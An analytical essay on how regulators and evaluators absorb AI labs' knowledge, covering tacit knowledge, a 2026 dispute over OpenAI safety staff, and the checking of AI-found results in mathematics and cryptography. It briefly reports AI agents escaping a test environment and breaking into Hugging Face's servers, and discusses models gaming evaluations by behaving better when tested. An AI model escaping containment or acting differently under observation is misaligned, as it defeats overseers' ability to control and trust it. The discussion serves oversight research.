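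Song and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that absorptive capacity improved firms' results. Researchers measured effort more often than any other part, but it had the smallest average effect. If the same is true of public bodies, what a regulator's staff know and who listens to them are better evidence that it can learn than a large budget is. Splitting the concept up also avoids the circular reasoning, because each part can be checked before the organisation has succeeded or failed.

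### Access, legal power and general expertise

Absorptive capacity is easy to confuse with access, which an overseer also needs. Access determines what information reaches the organisation (*θ* in the model), whereas absorptive capacity determines how much the organisation can learn from it. When METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from its public risk report, it had more access than ordinary readers. It could use those passages because it had spent years running its own evaluations.

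Legal power can increase an organisation's access or let it act on what it learns, but it doesn't help anyone understand a document. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. Tran also asks whether evidence of an error can reach a body with the authority to require a correction.

General expertise doesn't guarantee absorptive capacity either, because that capacity is specific to a field. An excellent statistician can check the arithmetic in a model evaluation without realising that the testers used weak prompts and so underestimated the model. With some experience of testing models, the same person might spot the problem immediately.

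### Does a theory of firms apply to regulators?

The psychology behind the theory applies to anyone, so officials, like engineers, learn more easily about things they partly understand. Agencies also need people who can translate outside knowledge for their colleagues. But the theory's account of why organisations invest in learning depends on profit. A firm that fails to learn from competitors loses sales, which gives it a reason to do more research. A regulator lacks this incentive because it sells nothing and legislators set its budget.

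Many regulators also do little research, the activity that builds absorptive capacity in the model. But Cohen and Levinthal note that firms also build it through manufacturing and by sending staff for training. Similarly, a testing body can build it by running its own evaluations, and a regulator that approves products may build it through the daily work of reviewing applications. An agency that has no regular contact with frontier models would have to build its capacity deliberately, and organisations are most likely to neglect this kind of investment when the knowledge is far from their normal work.

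The best direct evidence comes from *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a working paper by Ann Keller and colleagues for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. They asked whether public agencies use the same strategies as firms to keep up with new technology, and compared two cases. The US Food and Drug Administration alone regulates gene therapies, including those that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and developers must clear its review before they begin experimental treatment. Many bodies regulate connected and automated vehicles. Federal agencies set vehicle safety standards, states license drivers, and both look after roads. This division made sense when the driver was separate from the vehicle.

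Keller and colleagues found that agencies in these fields used several strategies to support their decisions with relevant expertise, some of them similar to those of firms. Unlike firms, the agencies treated absorptive capacity as a public good. They used their own resources to help other organisations assimilate, translate and use new knowledge, through practices that Keller and colleagues call "convening" and "seeding". A firm would rarely want to do this for its competitors, but a regulator can benefit because it can then draw on expertise that it does not employ. An AI agency might, for example, bring evaluators together to compare methods, or pay for early research on how to test models.

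The evidence appears to come from the interviews in *The capacity challenge* (2023), a dataset on the same question and the same two cases. The researchers spoke to 19 people about gene editing and 14 about vehicles, including officials, company leaders, scientists and lawyers. According to the dataset's summary, agencies made investments much like those of firms when they could afford to, and often understood the technology as well as the companies did. When money was short or recruitment was difficult, they found other ways to strengthen their technical ability. Some preferred these alternatives even without such constraints, because building up their own staff would have taken too long.

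This is encouraging for AI regulators, but several features of the research limit how far it applies to them. The researchers found many interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, and those who agreed to talk may have had better relations with the agencies than those who refused. The published transcripts date from July 2018 to April 2020, before the current generation of AI models. Interviews can show that officials seem well informed to the people who deal with them, but not how much the officials know or whether their decisions were right.

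The FDA is also an unusually favourable case. *Public Sector Technical Capacity* (Keller and Taymor, 2019) describes it as one of the federal agencies with the most support and power from Congress, and as likely to show close to the best a regulator can do. Its earlier experience with gene therapies prepared it adequately for CRISPR, as the theory of prior knowledge would predict. Few AI regulators have a comparable earlier technology to learn from.

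Even the FDA has trouble keeping its expertise. Modina, Ruggles and Makower (2024), in *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States*, surveyed investors and innovators in the field, who complained of staff turnover, administrative inefficiency and a lack of transparency at the agency. Companies waiting for approval have an interest in blaming the regulator. Still, turnover threatens absorptive capacity because experienced staff take much of it with them when they leave.

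The agencies in both cases also controlled access to a market. As *The capacity challenge* explains, companies often supported these agencies because they benefited from an official stamp of safety or effectiveness, and this support may have helped the agencies secure the money and political backing they needed to stay expert. AI labs have a similar reason to support a capable regulator when they need approval for a public release. They have much less reason to do so for internal deployment, because a model used only inside the company doesn't have to attract customers.

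## Tacit knowledge: what documents and test scores leave out

An evaluator with well-trained staff could read every document a lab has and still be unable to do what the lab's own researchers do. Those researchers rely partly on skills and habits of judgement they have never described to anyone. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that people can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how.

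Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Its opposite is explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of it as information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files.

Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with knowledge that is only secret, unwritten or complex. The passages that Anthropic removed from its February risk report were secret, but METR could read them like any other text once it had access. A researcher might tell new colleagues over lunch that a certain test gives low scores when the computers are busy. That knowledge is unwritten, but the researcher could record it in one email. A long mathematical proof is complex, but someone with enough training and patience can get all of it from the page.

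A disclosure law can make a lab reveal secrets, a good interviewer can collect what nobody has written down, and more training helps outsiders understand complex material. But to acquire tacit knowledge, people usually have to work alongside someone who has it or practise for a long time.

### What a lab could write down

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from explaining it.

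Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but it stays unspoken because of how people deal with one another. An expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to be told, or may not have noticed that one of their habits matters. Collins also includes deliberate secrets in this category. A law can force a company to reveal those, but not to describe a habit its staff haven't noticed.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. Physicists can write equations for balancing a bicycle. A rider can't solve them quickly enough to stay upright, though a machine might be able to.

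Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group does. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what the drivers in a particular city are likely to do, which people get only by taking part.

A lab could write down most of its relational knowledge if somebody asked the right questions. Somatic knowledge matters less in work done at a keyboard, though the ability to spot something odd in a page of output at a glance may be similar. A lab could perhaps build software to do that instead. Collective knowledge would be the hardest to hand over. A safety team's shared sense of what counts as worrying behaviour in a model is a likely example, because any written version would go out of date as the team saw new models and changed its mind.

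### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

Collins had begun by studying how laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it around 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build one. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even contact didn't guarantee success.

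Part of the difficulty was secrecy, because some scientists withheld information from competitors. But scientists also left out details they didn't know mattered. For example, one of the electrical leads had to be short. The builders of the first successful lasers had happened to place the parts close together, so they met this requirement without realizing it and didn't mention it in their articles. Visitors who copied the layout got it right without knowing why. Once scientists understood the problem, they could explain it in a sentence, which makes this a case of relational knowledge.

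Physicists in Moscow reported in the late 1970s that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly, a property that interested designers of gravitational-wave detectors. Western groups failed to reproduce the measurement for about twenty years. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins described how a team at Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after members of the Glasgow and Moscow groups had visited each other. The Glasgow team learned practical techniques, such as how to choose and grease the fine thread that held the crystal. It also learned to trust the Russians, which gave it a reason to keep trying when its own results were poor. Collins suggested that scientists should report how difficult a measurement was, so that others would know how much failure to expect.

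MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that weapons design depends on knowledge embodied in people. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, later generations would have to do something close to reinventing the weapons. In an article for The Independent, they described how Manhattan Project physicists had underestimated this kind of knowledge. The physicists expected trouble producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, but thought that turning it into a bomb would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had not foreseen.

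An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that capable outsiders can reconstruct the principles of a secret technology from public sources, but it gives much less reason to think that they could make the technology work without help. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how a government weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to see whether they could produce a credible design using only unclassified material. They did so within about three years, but they never had to build the bomb. When they wanted the result of a test explosion, they described the test in writing and experts at the laboratory worked out what would have happened.

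All of this evidence comes from a few cases chosen because something was hard to copy, so it can't show how often tacit knowledge is the main obstacle.

### Transfers inside companies

Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, compared tacit knowledge with other obstacles across a larger set of cases. He asked why good methods often fail to spread even within one company, where lawyers and trade secrets should be less of an obstacle than between companies. He had often found that one unit of a firm performed twice as well as a comparable unit, and in extreme cases ten times as well.

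Eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox, identified attempts to copy a practice from one unit to another. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit trying to learn it and a third party. He received 271 responses, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices. Respondents described delays, overspending and other difficulties at each stage, and rated nine possible causes. Szulanski then calculated how much each cause helped account for the difficulties.

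The three largest obstacles were:

- the receiving unit's lack of absorptive capacity (a weight of 0.54);
- causal ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which parts of a practice made it work (0.34);
- an arduous relationship, meaning that the two units were distant and found it hard to communicate (0.33).

Causal ambiguity is the closest of these to tacit knowledge. It describes the TEA laser well, since people with working lasers didn't know that the length of the lead mattered. A poor relationship makes this knowledge even harder to pass on, because people often need many conversations to share something they can't fully explain.

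In Szulanski's study, the learners' lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18 and the source's only 0.05, though managers tend to blame motivation when a good practice doesn't spread. These results probably don't apply to a reluctant lab, because Szulanski accepted companies only if they had strong incentives to share good practice and were already trying to do so. A lab dealing with its regulator, or with a customer that might become a competitor, has reasons to hold back that divisions of the same company don't have.

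The results have statistical limits too. Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis. A second analysis, using 142, gave the same three leading obstacles, but Szulanski warned that the sample might be too small to determine the other weights. The data included almost no transfers that companies had abandoned, and correlations can't prove what caused the difficulties.

Contrary to his expectations, units that were bad at making new routines stick reported fewer problems. He tentatively suggested that units with strong routines first had to unlearn their old ones. If so, an evaluator that has spent years perfecting a fixed set of tests could find it harder than a newcomer to adopt a lab's newer methods.

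### What the staff of an AI lab know

Much of what outsiders lack in AI is not tacit. In elicitation, for example, experimental supporting software more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result in Anthropic's speed-up test, and an outside tester with the file could have run it. The judgement needed to develop such software would be harder to acquire. When a model fails, someone has to decide whether it lacks the ability, misread the prompt or ran out of computing budget, and then choose what to try next. Experienced testers can write down advice, but they can't anticipate every failure. This judgement is probably tacit, although outsiders can develop it by practising on public models.

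Deciding whether to trust a test result also takes both facts that can be written down and judgment that is hard to explain. A lab can state how many times it ran a test, how much the scores varied and whether the answers might have been in the training data. If it doesn't, that information is secret or unwritten. A researcher who has watched a model for weeks may also doubt a score because it doesn't fit what they have seen, and may be unable to explain the doubt until further tests confirm it. An outsider without that experience is like the Western physicists who measured sapphire. When they got a poor result, they couldn't easily tell whether the original claim or their own technique was at fault.

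Some of the knowledge outsiders want doesn't exist yet, even inside the lab. Anthropic's staff learned what to look for in Mythos Preview only by using it.

They looked mostly at transcripts, the records of an agent's messages, commands and results. The transcripts are secret because they contain company code and research. The skill of reading them well is more likely to be tacit, since a reader has to know what normal work looks like before noticing that an agent has taken a suspicious shortcut. There is little direct evidence of how much experience helps. A lab could find out by hiding known problems in a set of transcripts and comparing how many its own staff, outside evaluators and newcomers found. If experienced outsiders did as well as staff, lack of access would be the main obstacle.

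If a lab discloses enough, outsiders can mostly work out which internal benchmarks matter. After Anthropic published both of Model 2's scores, Mowshowitz could suggest from outside why the company's capability index might be misleading. A lab could also write a few sentences on what each test predicts and when its staff ignore it. Some staff may be unable to explain why they rely on a benchmark, but they could still tell an outsider which one they rely on.

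Labs' staff also have a sense of how much a model speeds up their work, but that sense may be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. Models have improved enormously since then, so the trial is a poor guide to their present value, but it does give a reason to distrust people's impressions. Anthropic, too, thought its research staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview. Outsiders who lack this sense aren't missing much, and would learn more from timed comparisons, which a lab can publish.

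### People as carriers

Tacit knowledge moves with people. An agency that hires a lab's former researcher gets someone who has read thousands of transcripts, even if they bring no documents. Governments can also borrow staff through secondments (temporary transfers between employers), and evaluators such as METR have placed people inside labs.

The best-known moves have mostly benefited other labs. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in recent months. Of those who left OpenAI that year, John Schulman and Jan Leike joined Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own company. Former OpenAI researchers also started Anthropic, according to 10News. These moves make it harder for a single lab to keep a method to itself, but a regulator gains only if some of these people join it.

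The knowledge researchers bring also goes out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the models a researcher used a year ago had horizons about a tenth as long as the latest models have. General skills, such as designing a fair test, should last longer than familiarity with one model's quirks. Collective knowledge may fade fastest because it depends on staying in the group. An agency may therefore gain more from a steady flow of researchers on short stays than from a few permanent hires.

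Confidentiality agreements restrict some kinds of this knowledge more than others. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. An agreement can forbid someone to reveal a test score or describe an incident, but it can hardly stop a former employee from using a skill like transcript reading in a new job. Teaching that skill is harder to do without revealing confidential material, because people teach it by working through real cases together, and an AI lab's cases are full of such material. Staff who help an outside evaluator have to judge, often mid-conversation, how much they may say.

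A dispute over such conversations arose at OpenAI in October 2026. In July, the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

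Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. In a joint letter published on October 8, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that they had each heard different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said the company told him, but would not put in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruitment, and its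 IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the letter's statement that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In its statements to Forlini, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

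OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and the three researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But the dismissals could affect other staff whichever account is true. The letter's signatories argued that such abrupt terminations were making people afraid to speak up, and they feared that OpenAI might use the case to give outside auditors less access. An employee who isn't sure what they may share can stay safe by sending only approved documents. The evaluator would then lose the informal explanations that help make sense of those documents.

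### Is knowledge about AI easier to copy?

The comparison with Collins's cases may exaggerate how much outsiders need personal contact, because an AI model is a file that can be copied exactly. A laboratory that wants a laser or a bomb has to build it, but an AI lab could give an evaluator a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, along with the code that runs it and a log of everything it has done.

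This objection is a good one when the aim is to use a model, since someone can run a copy without knowing how its makers trained it. It is weaker when the aim is to judge one. A log may record that an agent deleted a file, but a reader still has to work out whether the deletion was routine tidying or an attempt to hide a mistake. Pedota notes that explicit knowledge spreads through a firm fairly easily, but tacit knowledge requires recipients already proficient in the same field. Perfect copies don't remove that requirement, but they give outsiders something to practise on, so an evaluator with lasting access to a model and its logs could develop much of the skill without a lab's help.

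AI may also help companies write down what their staff know. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo turned unwritten engineering knowledge into 87 "skills", short packages of instructions that tell AI agents, for example, which tools to use and which rules to follow. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal works at Yahoo, and the time savings are the engineers' own estimates. Deployment procedures and company rules are also the sort of knowledge that people can state when asked, so the result is better evidence about unwritten knowledge than about tacit knowledge.

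Written guidance can also hurt performance. Bakal cites one study in which files explaining a software project to AI agents cut the agents' running time by 28%, and another in which such files lowered the agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. A lab that hurriedly documented its methods for a regulator might produce a similar mix of useful and misleading instructions.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) argues that tacit judgement is gradually becoming explicit because experts now exercise it through AI tools. When a senior engineer corrects an agent's draft or rejects its plan, the system records the decision, and developers can train a later model on it. If this works, outsiders might one day get a lab's experience in reading transcripts by buying a model trained on it. Catrinescu has no measurement of how fast tacit judgement is becoming explicit, and treats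 the rate as the least certain number in the paper's economic model. Employment data cited in the paper suggest that AI has so far replaced documented knowledge more readily than tacit knowledge. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on documented knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that depend on practice and mentoring.

Evaluators who depend on such tools could also lose skills. Catrinescu describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors began using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Doctors found a growth in 28.4% of procedures done without AI in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall. An evaluator could guard against the same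 problem by having its staff read some transcripts unaided and checking what they miss.

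## Checking a result and understanding it

Outsiders can sometimes confirm what a lab found without the tacit knowledge needed to find it. In 2026 the labs' models produced major results in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography, and outsiders absorbed some of them within days. Other things the labs know are much harder to pass on.

A result is checkable if an outsider can confirm it with far fewer resources than it took to produce. An outsider understands a result if they can explain, adapt and extend it.

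Checking a solution can take far less work than finding one, as in the logic problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list once. If someone claims that a puzzle has no solution, however, nobody knows a check that is always so short.

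### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even understand the proof.

Ordinary peer review gives less assurance. The journal Frontiers of Computer Science published an article claiming to settle the most famous open question in the field, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. A Lean version of the argument would have had to prove that assumption or declare it openly.

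A machine-checked proof establishes only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the announced result. A theorem about an algorithm's speed, for example, depends heavily on what counts as one step. If a definition let a computer multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step, 3-SAT would have a fast algorithm. The proof checker Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would mean almost nothing for real computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that Lean proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that checking the statement often requires human experts.

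Reading a theorem and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading the proof, so checking the result stays quick. Understanding it takes more work, because the kernel's check doesn't show which idea made the proof succeed or where else that idea might apply.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In August 2026 the best known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307^*n* steps for a puzzle with *n* variables, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems. Each extra variable multiplied the work by about 1.307. Researchers had kept lowering this number, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least *c*^*n* steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number *c* greater than 1. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this conjecture.

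On October 26, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had refuted the hypothesis. It published a manuscript and a Lean proof, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Each variable therefore multiplies the work by e^(1/√log *n*), a factor that falls as puzzles get larger. If we ignore constants and use natural logarithms, the factor is 1.46 for a thousand variables, 1.31 for a million and 1.21 for a trillion. It eventually drops below any fixed *c* greater than 1, which the hypothesis ruled out. By the same rough calculation, the new algorithm becomes faster than the old one at about 1.1 million variables, where both would need far more steps than any computer could perform.

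Lean did most of the checking, but experts still took some time to be satisfied. The day after the announcement, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that independent examination was still under way. A November 1 post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) assumed for the sake of discussion that the labs' recent proofs were correct.

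Some outsiders understood the result almost as quickly. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reported that researchers had found simpler proofs within days. About a month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they described as elementary and self-contained. A simpler proof is good evidence of understanding, because whoever writes it has to work out which parts of the original argument are necessary.

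Mazor and Pass said they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, although the main ideas were their own (statement reproduced in Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). OpenAI's commercial product helped outsiders understand something that its internal system had discovered. If this works in other fields, outsiders may learn faster as the models they can buy improve.

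Even so, the results of 2026 came faster than people could study them. When the refutation appeared, Aaronson wrote that researchers were still struggling "to digest the previous courses". A month earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists had accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that the real goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

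STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of this. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as recent editions received. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much attention. A Lean proof can reduce the time reviewers spend looking for errors, but someone still has to decide which papers are worth learning from.

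### Cryptography, where governments had to respond

A discovery in cryptography can require people to change working systems before they have time to study it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use.

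The HAWK attack was easy to check. As Green explained, it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover secret keys. The AES attack was a subtler speedup, and confirming it required checking an argument.

Anthropic's next results concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for protecting data against quantum computers, use this kind of cryptography. On November 16, Anthropic shared its findings with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. Anthropic published the findings on November 30, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day.

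The main finding was a quantum algorithm for attacking some of these problems. Its running time grows roughly as *n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*), where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(*k*) is a factor that grows with *k*. Someone without the right background could badly misread this formula by leaving out poly(*k*) and the hidden constants. Both standards set *n* at 256, which has a base-2 logarithm of 8, so the attack would then seem to take 256^8, or 2^64, steps. Large computing clusters can perform that many ordinary operations. CIRG, which used AI models to help estimate the actual number of operations, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations than that and are still far beyond practical reach.

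CIRG's members also knew that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising *k* and keeping *n* fixed, whereas the new algorithm has its advantage when *n* grows. The panel expected improvements to the attack and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand quantum computers.

Other specialists quickly passed this on to the people who run computer systems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported the reviewers' view in the security press on the day of publication. A day later, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, explained that the algorithms did not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto and Ryan acted as Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeepers, but for a whole profession.

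On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, and two other government bodies disclosed something more serious, in much less detail. In a joint statement reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. They did not identify the affected algorithms. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

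Experts tried to work out the answer from guidance in which the NSA told operators to look for several unapproved methods, including elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones. Much of the web's encryption relies on elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving one off its list doesn't imply that it is insecure. Garrett still found one detail of the guidance slightly odd.

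Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected other informed opinions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, an older method, were affected. Valsorda thought RSA might be acceptable for now. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories. These people had plenty of absorptive capacity, but without the findings they could not even settle which algorithms were at risk.

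Two official bodies commented on December 3. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography. It said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it gave no details of any attack (NIST, 2026). Soghoian took those results to be the published lattice work, which would mean that NIST had not addressed the secret findings.

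Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was clearer about what had happened. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the secret discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned other algorithms. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, so the public had a second government's confirmation but no further details to check. The British agency also kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

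On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, and that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Rushing the replacement is expensive, so this is indirect evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the labs coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

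The government had probably known for some time. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 7 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cited anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If so, the NSA was worried enough to intervene at least a month before the public heard anything. The agency was also considering security clearances for such research and a right to see important findings first.

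### What made learning fast

The cryptography cases are a useful comparison because the lattice results and the secret weaknesses came to public attention in the same week and the same field. CIRG could publish a cost estimate two weeks after some of its members first saw the lattice results, but equally capable experts who had to guess at the secret findings disagreed about the basic facts. Most of that difference is due to willingness to disclose.

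A lab can let outsiders check some results without publishing its method. If it can fully break a cipher, outsiders can choose a secret key and the lab can show that it can recover the key. This wouldn't work for an attack that weakens a cipher but still requires too much computation to break it. The labs and governments saw no immediate threat to the public, so the December weaknesses may be of this kind. Secrecy may also be justified when millions of systems depend on a weak algorithm, but the public then has to rely on the few people who know the details.

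Learning also depended on having something that could be checked. Working code made the HAWK attack easy to confirm, and Lean greatly reduced the work of confirming the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Without working code or Lean, reviewers would have had to search long arguments for mistakes.

Institutions needed existing experts even when a result could be checked. A bank could not tell from a correct proof about lattices alone whether to change its systems. CIRG could answer that question because its members already knew how the standards worked and how much computation earlier attacks required. A government that had waited until November 30 to start training cryptographers would have learned very little from the same papers.

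These experts could compare results because they shared formal definitions. Researchers agreed long ago on what 3-SAT is and how to count an algorithm's steps, so Mazor and Pass could be sure that they had proved the same result as the labs by different means. Cryptographers have also settled what it means to break a cipher, though the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose comments Soghoian reports, noted that they define "broken" differently from most people.

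The labs' discoveries seem easier for outsiders to absorb than most of what the labs know. Green observes that many of the exciting recent results in mathematics were easy to verify, often because they included a machine-checkable proof. Companies have good reason to announce such results because they are hard to dispute. A lab's knowledge of how its agents behave over months of work is rarely as easy to verify.

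### Claims about safety, honesty and research speed

A claim that a model can do something dangerous often meets all the conditions. If a lab says that its model can break into a web browser, security experts can run the attack and see whether it succeeds. One working attack is enough to prove the claim, just as one valid solution is enough to prove that a 3-SAT puzzle can be solved.

A claim that a model will not do something dangerous is more like a claim that a puzzle has no solution. If a model completes *N* independent test tasks without attempting sabotage, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of attempted sabotage is below about 3/*N*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without attempted sabotage, and someone would have to judge each one correctly. Even then, the result would apply only to work resembling the tests.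 A model that recognised the tests and behaved better during them could pass every one.

Cryptographers have long had a similar problem, because nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are secure. They trust a cipher after many capable people have tried to break it and failed. So CIRG asked the labs to publish their unsuccessful attacks too, and how much effort each took. AI labs could do the same for attempts to make a model misbehave. But anyone can spend years attacking the same cipher, whereas a model may be closed to outsiders and replaced within months. The December discoveries also show that experts can miss weaknesses even after a lot of study.

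Researchers also lack a shared formal language for claims about honesty. Nobody can prove in Lean that a model is honest without first defining honesty in mathematical terms. A model can be honest but mistaken, or mislead people with true statements, so checking whether its statements are true isn't enough. Narrower claims are easier to check. If a lab says its agents accurately report what they did, an outsider with the full logs can compare a sample of reports with the recorded actions.

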